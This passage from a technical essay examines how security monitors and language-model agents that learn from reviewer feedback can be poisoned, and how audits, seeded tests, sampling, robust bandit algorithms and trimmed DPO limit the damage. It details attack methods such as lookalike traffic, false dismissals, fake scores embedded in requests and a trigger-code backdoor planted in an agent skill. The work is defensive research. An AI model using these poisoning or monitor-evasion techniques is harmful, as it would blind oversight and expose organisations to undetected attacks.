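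Datadog, which sells a similar tool, limits each memory to one detection rule but applies it to all of a company's code. A bad memory about passwords therefore can't hide database flaws, but it can make the tool apply an assumption that is true of one team's code to every other team's code.

Administrators may not have time to examine every lesson, but other models could do some of the work. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called Execute-Distill-Verify. Two different models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and drafts lessons, and the first two then vote on each draft separately. A lesson enters the memory only if both approve it.

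To measure the effect of the votes, Zhu and colleagues had people judge whether draft lessons from customer-service tasks were correct.

| Rule for keeping a lesson | Lessons kept | Correct, among those kept | Wrong lessons rejected | Correct lessons lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| First reviewer approves | 80% | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Second reviewer approves | 76.8% | 91.7% | 68% | 12% |
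| Both approve | 68% | 96.5% | 88% | 18% |

Out of 100 drafts, the double vote let through about two wrong lessons instead of 20, but it also rejected about 14 correct ones. This would be a good trade for most monitors, since losing a correct lesson usually means some repeated false alarms, while a wrong lesson can make the monitor miss a violation.

The two reviewers also seem to have made different mistakes. One approved 40% of the wrong lessons and the other 32%. They both approved the same 12%, roughly the 13% expected if their mistakes were independent. This is encouraging, because a second reviewer with the same misconceptions as the first would add very little. But these lessons were wrong by accident, whereas an adversary would look for cases that mislead both models. Zhu and colleagues warn that different models can share errors. Their reviewers also read only the existing evidence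 and never tested a lesson on a new attempt.

In a separate test, they chose cases in which the agent had retrieved a wrong lesson. The agent made the corresponding error in 50% of 60 attempts. Deleting the lesson reduced the error rate to 30%, and correcting it reduced the rate to 20%. Administrators might therefore do better to replace a bad lesson with a correct one than to only reject it.

Such reviewers would find it harder to catch a lesson drawn from lookalikes, because the evidence supports it. They would be most likely to catch it by rejecting it as too general, which Zhu and colleagues' method allows. Fifty-one harmless emails don't show that all urgent emails from unfamiliar domains are harmless, but a reviewer who has seen only those 51 may not think of the exceptions.

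### Comparing versions before release

Bursztein suggests several ways to compare a retrained monitor with the old one before releasing it. In a dark launch, the new version processes live events in the background while the old one still raises the alarms. A backtest runs the new version on past events. An A/B test gives the new version a fraction of the live traffic, which exposes that fraction to any new mistakes.

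The most useful result is a list of the events that the old version flagged and the new one ignored. If the team sorts this list by office, the small office's 22 missing alarms a day will be obvious, even if the new version raises 22 more elsewhere. Somebody still has to review the events, because a monitor trained on honest dismissals will also ignore some that the old version flagged.

This comparison can miss gradual poisoning. If each weekly version tolerates 1% more suspicious traffic than the last, consecutive versions will differ only slightly, but after a year the monitor will tolerate 68% more. Comparing each new version with one from a year earlier would expose this. Neither comparison would reveal a triggered miss if no event in the traffic contains the trigger.

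Bursztein also recommends a "golden dataset", a trusted test set of attacks and normal content that a new version must classify correctly before launch. Unlike a check on the verdicts, this can catch truthful poisoning, because it tests what the monitor does. If the set contains urgent phishing emails from unfamiliar domains, a monitor that has stopped flagging them will fail, even though all 51 dismissals were correct.

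However, an overall score can hide a narrow blind spot. Suppose the set contains 1,000 violations, 20 of them from the small office, and the old version catches 90% of each group. If the new version misses everything from the office but catches 92% of the rest, its overall rate is still about 90%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Small office (20 violations) | 18 caught | 0 caught |
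| Everywhere else (980 violations) | 882 caught | 902 caught |
| Overall | 90.0% | 90.2% |

A team that looked only at the overall score would release the new version as a slight improvement.

Scoring each group separately would solve this. A monitor that normally catches 90% of violations has a one in a thousand chance of missing three in a row, so three examples can be enough to show that it has stopped flagging a group entirely. Detecting a smaller decline takes many more examples. Choosing the groups is harder, since a blind spot might depend on a file name or an hour of the day that nobody thought to test.

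If the team takes all its test violations from past confirmations, the test set won't contain any kind that a corrupt reviewer has always dismissed. An adversary who knows what is in the set can also avoid poisoning the monitor's response to those cases.

### Planting known violations

After releasing the monitor, a team can insert a known violation into the live stream, for instance by sending a fake phishing email. This seeded test shows whether the monitor raises an alarm and, if it does, whether a reviewer wrongly dismisses it.

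The best evidence on seeded tests comes from airports. Many use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it had planted one. Airports use the results to measure screeners' performance. They also hope that showing threats more often, even fake ones, will counteract people's tendency to miss rare targets.

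In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fake threats that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who did better on the fake threats also did better on the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. For a screener with the average 79% chance of passing, that would mean about 85%.

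The planted threats were easier to find than the smuggled items, so a screener who finds 90% of planted threats will probably find a smaller share of real ones. Buser and colleagues therefore see the scores as a good way to compare screeners or follow changes over time, but not as a replacement for covert tests. They also note that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the software shows that it planted nothing there. A security analyst could make the same mistake after learning that an alarm wasn't a test.

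Some planted threats look fake. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) found that in about one in six images, the threat lies at an odd angle to the other objects. After 83 screeners inspected 600 of the images, the researchers estimated that without such flaws the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The flaws were much more common among loose items in a tray than in bags, so the airport could avoid many of them by choosing where to plant the threats.

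Unrealistic tests could do more harm when the monitor learns from them. If all the fake phishing emails came from the same test server, the monitor might learn to flag that server, and would then pass every test while ignoring real phishing. If a reviewer dismisses one of the fake emails, the team should correct that verdict before the monitor trains on it.

Another difficulty is that reliable scores require many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, on a scale where 1 means that differences between scores reflect only real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the screener, and reaching that level took 214 threats on average.

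The airport planted threats in about 3% of images. At that rate, a security analyst who reviews 20 alarms a day would take about eight months to see 100 seeded tests. A security team could still pool its analysts' results to track overall performance, but would struggle to identify one weak or corrupt analyst.

The airport's records also covered only hits and misses on planted threats, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score. A security team can avoid this by planting harmless events too. But it can plant only the kinds of violation it has thought of, and to find the others it has to review real events that the monitor ignored.

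### Sampling the silence

If a share v of the ignored events are violations, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of including at least one violation, a random sample of the ignored events must contain at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − v) cases, where v is the fraction of ignored events that are violations. If v is 1%, that means 299 cases, which a team could review in a few weeks.

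A blind spot is usually much harder to find. Suppose it covers one in 1,000 of the events the monitor ignores, and 30% of the events inside it are violations. If the monitor makes no other mistakes, only 0.03% of ignored events are violations, and a random sample needs about 10,000 cases. Reviewing them at 100 a day would take more than three months, and the adversary may well have finished by then. An auditor who knew where to look would need only nine cases from inside the blind spot.

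Dividing the ignored events into groups and sampling from them saves the auditor a lot of work only if the auditor has some idea which groups to suspect. Otherwise, the auditor has to sample from every group. A group as small as the blind spot contains one event in 1,000, so there would be 1,000 groups. Taking nine cases from each would mean checking 9,000 cases, hardly fewer than before.

Other checks can provide this. An auditor can start with groups whose alarms have recently fallen, or with events that the old version flagged and the new one ignores. Stored lessons can also guide the search, because each describes the events it may hide. A company with 200 lessons could check nine ignored events for each, or 1,800 in all. Even if all nine were harmless, the auditor could be 95% confident only that violations made up less than about 28% of the events that lesson hides. If a lesson hid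 one violation in every 100 events, the auditor would need to check 299 of them for a 95% chance of finding a violation.

This kind of sampling can expose both false-label and truthful poisoning, because an honest auditor looks at the ignored violations afresh. The search takes slightly longer while an adversary is still sending lookalikes. In the running example, the lookalikes dilute the phishing among the ignored emails, which raises the necessary sample from nine emails to 14. Sampling can't find a triggered miss that the adversary hasn't used yet.

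### When every verdict is correct

Truthful poisoning would pass every check of whether the verdicts are correct. The record would name an honest reviewer, a second analyst would agree with the verdicts, and an administrator could open every dismissed email without finding a mistake. Auditors must therefore also ask who caused the events and whether those events are representative of what the monitor will face later.

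Leaving out each source in turn shows whether the monitor's conclusion depends on any one of them. If one sender was behind all 51 lookalikes, leaving that sender out brings the estimated precision back to 0.30, and the monitor keeps raising alarms. The full update would then let a single source determine how the monitor treats everyone else, which is a good reason to hold it back.

An adversary with 51 addresses would pass this test, because leaving out any one of them barely changes the estimate. The auditor would have to group the emails by something harder to vary, such as when someone registered the domains or which company hosts them. Timing can help too. If reviewers normally dismiss about 70 of these alarms a month, 51 extra dismissals in one month is about six times the usual random variation.

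The cause could still be a new supplier, as in the earlier example. Bursztein also warns against assuming that whoever benefits from abuse is responsible for it. Attackers have promoted innocent people's content to hide their own activity or to get those people punished. The auditor can leave blame undecided and decide only how far the monitor should generalise from these events.

The monitor could learn only that this supplier's emails are harmless, and still raise alarms about other unfamiliar domains. But if the supplier is really the adversary, this would exempt the very sender that the adversary plans to use. The company should therefore make such exceptions only for senders it has verified by other means, such as a signed contract. Even then, the exception shouldn't cover emails that ask for a password, because somebody could break into the supplier's account.

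With insiders, the team usually knows who caused an event, so it can refuse to train on verdicts that people give about their own code or activity. This would stop a developer from writing a vulnerability and dismissing the alarm, but not from writing harmless lookalike code and letting an honest colleague dismiss the alarms. If one developer's code caused most of the dismissals behind a memory, an auditor has good reason to check some of that developer's code that the scanner now ignores. The pattern will often have an innocent explanation, though, since whoever writes most of the database code will also cause most of the database alarms.

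## Training methods that limit the damage

Audits are meant to keep bad feedback out of training. Designers can also change how the monitor learns, so that any bad feedback that gets through does less harm. The simplest way to do this is to change the rewards.

### Paying more for a confirmed alarm

In the running example, a confirmed alarm earns 1, a dismissed alarm costs 0.25, and the monitor falls silent when precision drops below 0.20. Suppose the designer raises the reward for a confirmed alarm to 5. The break-even precision becomes

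0.25 / (5 + 0.25) = 0.048.

The 51 lookalikes now have little effect. The 30 confirmed alarms add 150 to the monitor's total reward and the 121 dismissed ones subtract 30.25, so the monitor keeps raising alarms. To make it stop, the adversary would have to send 531 lookalikes.

| Reward for a confirmed alarm | Lookalikes needed | False dismissals needed | False alarms tolerated per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
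| 1 | 51 | 11 | 4 |
| 5 | 531 | 26 | 20 |
| 20 | 2,331 | 29 | 80 |

A higher reward helps much less against an accomplice, because each false dismissal now takes away a reward of 5. Whatever the reward, the accomplice never needs more than 30 false dismissals, because once they have dismissed the alarms on all 30 phishing emails, no alarm earns a reward.

The drawback is a longer review queue. The monitor may now raise up to 20 false alarms for each real one. At half an hour each, reviewers could spend ten hours on false alarms to find one phishing email. Overloaded reviewers may also start dismissing real alarms. An adversary who sends 530 lookalikes would not silence the monitor but could still use up 265 hours of review.

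A change in the rewards may also have little effect on what a model learns, as Canale's mixed results with a larger penalty showed.

### Telling an agent that misses are worse

A designer can give a language-model agent the same priorities through written instructions. The instructions for AIDA, the alert-investigation agent in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, state that missing an attack is substantially worse than passing a harmless alert to an analyst. AIDA may close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has investigated thoroughly. On average, it made 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before passing one on.

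AIDA missed only 3.1% of attacks, far fewer than the five other approaches. It sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. Only 12 of the roughly 230 alerts it sent were harmless, so the extra caution wasted little of the analysts' time.

AIDA wrongly escalated about 1.2% of the harmless alerts in this test, where 18% of all alerts came from attacks. The same error rate would create more needless work per attack in a typical queue, where attacks are rarer. The security centre described earlier received at least 24,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% were true attacks. At that centre, AIDA would produce about 280 needless escalations a day for two or three attacks.

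The researchers never removed the sentence about costs on its own, so it is also unclear how much it contributed. They tested a single agent that had this sentence but not AIDA's separate reviewer and judge. On a smaller set of alerts, the agent caught 50 of 54 attacks, as many as the full system, but raised five false alarms instead of one. However, its instructions also contained other useful advice, such as not to treat an empty search as proof that an alert is harmless. Some models couldn't use the instructions well. With the full design, the small model Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attacks.

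AIDA doesn't learn from analysts' verdicts, so dismissals can't change how it prioritizes alerts. However, it missed all three attack alerts whose log entries differed from harmless ones only in the time and a process number.

### A budget for false verdicts

Theorists have designed learners that still work when some of the feedback is false. Standard bandit algorithms treat every reward as accurate, and *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) points out that a small amount of corruption can make them discard the best action. A robust algorithm instead assumes a corruption budget, C, an upper limit on the total amount by which an adversary changes the rewards. On the scale used earlier, each false dismissal changes an alarm's reward from 1 to 0, which uses one unit of the budget.

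Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, analysed an algorithm that tries every remaining action equally often and drops one only when its average reward is clearly too low. After N trials of an action, chance can distort its average, and the adversary can shift it by at most C/N. The algorithm therefore treats each average as uncertain by

√(log(2KT/δ) / N) + C/N,

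where K is the number of actions, T is the number of rounds and δ is the accepted probability of failure. It drops an action only if its average trails the best by more than twice this amount.

In the running example, an accomplice who wrongly dismisses 11 of the 30 phishing emails lowers the average reward for alarms to 0.19, just below the 0.20 for silence. With a budget C of 11 and N of 100 alarms, C/N is 0.11, so the algorithm wouldn't drop alarms unless their average reward fell more than 0.22 below that of silence. As honest verdicts accumulate, the average for alarms climbs back towards 0.30.

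Wang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this algorithm's regret, here the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action, is at most of the order of

Σ (log T / Δₖ) + KC,

where the sum covers the inferior actions and Δₖ is how much worse each one is than the best. They also prove that an attacker can force any algorithm to lose an amount of the order of KC, so there is little room for improvement. In comparison, a successful attack on an ordinary learner makes it lose reward in almost every round.

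But while the algorithm is undecided, it tries silence as often as it raises alarms. With a budget of 50, a million emails and a 5% chance of failure, it would need roughly 10,000 trials of each action, and staying silent 10,000 times would let through about 3,000 phishing emails. A monitor could avoid this because its designer already knows the reward for silence. It could keep raising alarms until their average reward, plus the full allowance for chance and corruption, fell below that known reward.

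Choosing the budget is harder, because the algorithm may fail completely if the adversary exceeds it. Wang and colleagues also designed a version that doesn't need to know C, but its regret grows with C². Learners that do very well on honest data are especially vulnerable. If a learner has regret of only R without an attack, corruption of about R can make it lose reward in almost every round. For a learner with regret of about √T, that is only about 1,000 false dismissals in a million events, ignoring constants. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (2026) describes a similar result for learners that use d features, where corruption on the order of R/d can be enough.

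Features bring another danger. Suppose a team has reviewers check a random 1% of the events that the monitor would ignore, and the monitor counts each of those verdicts 100 times to make up for the unchecked events. One false verdict then counts 100 times. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) considers an adversary who exploits this by tampering only when the learner tries something rare. The paper's algorithm limits how much any one reward can move its estimates. Its regret is on the order of √(dT log K) + dC, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is close to the best possible, but the learner again has to know the corruption budget C.

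*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) adapts the idea to human comparisons. The method gives less weight to a comparison when the learner has little data on similar cases, since a false label does the most damage there. It optimizes for the worst share α of outcomes, and the loss from C false labels grows in proportion to C/α. A designer who cares about the worst 5% of outcomes may therefore have to accept up to 20 times as much damage per false label as one who cares about the average. This is a problem for monitors because their designers care most about rare misses.

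### Preference tuning with flipped labels

The three researchers who showed how to attack DPO by flipping labels have also designed a defence. For each comparison, DPO makes the following loss as small as possible:

−log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]).

Here w is the answer that won, l is the answer that lost, π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from l to w. A flipped label swaps w and l, so training shifts probability from the better answer to the worse one.

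In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) reuse the attacker's calculation of how each flipped label would affect training. The size of that effect doesn't depend on which answer was labeled better, so the defender can calculate the damage each flip could do without knowing which labels are false. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest potential damage, where K is the maximum number of labels the defender thinks an attacker could have flipped. Soft-Trim-K keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

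If N is the number of comparisons and s is the highest potential damage among those that remain, the surviving flips can change the average training push by at most

Ks / (N − K).

Deleting honest comparisons adds a second error. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two errors together can move the model from the one honest data would have produced, however long training lasts. The proof assumes a log-linear model, weights that stay within a fixed distance of their starting values, and a K at least as large as the true number of flips.

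The limit on the training push doesn't prove that trimming is better than ordinary DPO. When the defender calculates this limit from the damage scores alone, it is never lower than the worst case for keeping every comparison, because deleting an honest comparison can distort training nearly as much as flipping it. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether trimming helps.

Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences. The table shows how far each model is from one trained on unflipped labels, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two models behave identically.

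| Attack | DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the comparisons with the highest potential damage | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Steers the model towards a chosen target | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first row is close to a best case for Trim-K, because the attacker flipped the same kind of comparison that the method deletes. In the second row, where all three methods also penalised moving far from the starting weights, trimming reduced the distance by only 9%. An adversary with a particular violation in mind is more like the attacker in the second row. A corrupt reviewer would rarely control 30% of the verdicts. In tests with fewer flips, the defences' loss of honest information could do more harm than the attack.

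### Correct dismissals use none of the budget

These guarantees all concern the gap between reported and true feedback. Reviewers correctly dismissed the 51 lookalikes, so there is no gap, no labels were flipped, and none of the corruption budget was used. With a budget of zero, Trim-K is the same as ordinary DPO, and Ni and Lai's method gives every comparison full weight.

Setting a larger budget as a precaution would make the monitor slower to stop raising alarms. But once precision has dropped to 0.199, staying silent earns more reward in the running example than raising alarms, so a robust algorithm that eventually stopped raising them would satisfy its guarantee.

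*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) mentions a "fake user" model, which limits the number of rounds that an adversary disturbs. A similar approach could help a monitor if its designer allowed for up to 51 events arranged by an adversary. With 30 confirmed alarms out of 151, the precision without those events could be as high as 30 out of 100, so the monitor would keep raising alarms. However, it would also do so if a new supplier had sent the 51 emails. The designer would also have to guess how many events an adversary could cause, and a spammer can send far more harmless emails than an accomplice can safely dismiss.

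Reward weighting doesn't require such a guess. It multiplied the number of lookalikes needed to poison the monitor by ten, but only about doubled the number of false dismissals needed. It therefore helps most with lookalikes, where corruption budgets help least.

### Poison that ends up in written instructions

These calculations don't apply to stored lessons, because a language model can turn a few cases into a rule that covers thousands. Two studies have tested what happens when feedback is used to rewrite an agent's instructions.

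In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) attacked prompt optimisers, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites another model's instructions using scores for that model's answers. They used harmful requests in training, then measured the share of other harmful requests that the model obeyed. The table gives the largest rise above the starting share across 50 rewriting steps, in percentage points.

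| What the optimiser received | Rise in harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests, scored for helpfulness | −2 |
| Harmful requests, scored for correctness | 18 |
| Harmful requests containing fake scores | 23 |
| The same, with each request clearly marked off | 7 |
| Harmful requests, scored for harmfulness | 48 |

False scores did the most damage, but writing fake scores into the requests also worked well for an adversary who couldn't change the real ones. The defence in the fourth row marks where each request begins and ends, so the optimiser can distinguish a fake score in the user's text from a real one. This removed most of the effect without making the answers less helpful. A triage agent that learns from emails needs the same protection, because a phishing email could contain text that imitates an analyst's verdict.

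The second row is closer to truthful poisoning. The scores were genuine and the adversary chose only the requests, but the instructions still became less safe. The helpfulness scorer probably also penalised harmful answers, while the correctness scorer gave less weight to safety. Marking off the requests wouldn't help here, because they contain no fake scores.

In *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied poisoned feedback in SkillOpt, software that maintains a written "skill" for an agent. SkillOpt compares the agent's answers with reference answers, uses a language model to propose edits after failures, and keeps the edited skill if it scores higher on a separate set of validation questions. The attacker could contribute only questions and reference answers. The attacker added a made-up code to 30% of the 400 training questions and replaced their correct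 answers with a fixed phrase.

In all three runs, the final skill contained a rule linking the code to the phrase. The agent gave the phrase for all 200 test questions with the code and for none of the 200 without it. In the run where Koh and colleagues had an unpoisoned skill for comparison, the two skills scored almost the same on ordinary questions, 169 and 171 out of 200.

The bad rule got through, even though the validation questions were all honest, because SkillOpt accepts or rejects a group of edits together. In a separate test, the bad rule alone left the validation score at 0.17, while a useful edit raised it to about 0.37 with or without the bad rule. The useful edit therefore got the bad one accepted too. Koh and colleagues suggest testing each edit separately and recording which feedback led to it, but they didn't test either defence. Separate tests would need to be more reliable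 than this one, because random variation let the bad rule through by itself in 3 of 10 attempts.

The same attack failed on spreadsheet tasks. Under SkillOpt's instructions, the model had to write general rules and leave out specific values, so the attacker's exact text disappeared. When the researchers relaxed this instruction, the model wrote exact rules in all three runs, though a limit on the number of edits kept them out of the skill in two. Neither obstacle would make a good defence for a monitor. A ban on specific values would also remove useful lessons, such as the one address a benefits provider writes from.

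### Scope, expiry and rollback

People can approve lessons one by one, and designers can also limit the effect of a mistaken approval by narrowing which events each lesson covers. The wording of the rule mattered in Koh and colleagues' three runs. A rule that named the exact code almost never affected questions with similar codes, while a rule in another run that covered the whole family of codes affected all of those questions.

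When a monitor learns from a dismissed alarm, the safest scope for the lesson is one that an adversary can't easily choose, such as a single verified sender. But a company with 200 suppliers might then need 200 lessons instead of one broad one.

An expiry date ends a learned exception unless somebody renews it. People seldom go back to old exceptions, as the SigmaHQ rules showed. SkillOpt had a similar problem, because two of the three bad rules ended up in a section that its regular edits couldn't change.

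The renewal should depend on new verdicts. If the lesson about urgent emails expired and the monitor flagged the next ten, there would be a 97% chance that at least one was phishing, assuming the lookalikes had stopped. If the adversary were still sending enough to hold precision near 20%, the chance would be 89%. The adversary would also have to send new lookalikes before every renewal and risk discovery each time.

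Short expiry dates create work for reviewers. A company with 200 lessons that last 90 days would face about 800 renewals a year, or three per working day, and reviewers might start to approve them without checking them. A sensible compromise may be to have lessons that suppress alarms expire sooner than lessons that make the monitor stricter.

Rollback restores the monitor to an earlier state after someone discovers that it has learned a bad lesson. This is much easier when lessons are stored as text than when they are stored in the model's weights. When Koh and colleagues deleted the bad rule from one skill, the agent stopped giving the attacker's phrase altogether, and its score on ordinary questions stayed at 174 out of 200. With a retrained model, a team would have to restore old weights and lose everything the model had learned since, or train it again without the bad feedback.

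Deleting the original feedback may not be enough. Koh and colleagues cite SkillJack, an attack in which poisoned experiences become skills that keep working after the records behind them are gone. A team therefore needs to know which lessons came from which feedback. It should also run the restored monitor on the events that arrived while the bad lesson was active, because a rollback changes only later decisions and the phishing emails may already be in inboxes.

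### Lower priority instead of silence

A designer can also let feedback reorder the alarm queue but not remove alarms from it. After 51 correct dismissals, alarms about urgent emails from unfamiliar domains would drop to the bottom, but the monitor would still raise them. If a victim later reported one of these emails, investigators could find the others straight away.

Low-priority alarms are useful only if somebody reads some of them. Suppose 1,000 pile up, including the 100 urgent emails, and 30 of those emails are phishing while the other 970 alarms are harmless. A reviewer who opened about 100 alarms at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one phishing email, which would take 20 days at five a day. The auditor in the earlier blind-spot example needed about 10,000 random checks, because most of the events a monitor ignores were never suspicious.

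Twenty days may still be far too long. A thief who can empty a bank account in an hour gains as much from a delayed alarm as from a missing one. Lowering an alarm's priority therefore protects better against slow attacks, such as an intruder who stays in a network for months, than against quick thefts. For violations that cause harm within minutes, the designer could set a minimum priority that feedback cannot lower, and accept the resulting false alarms.
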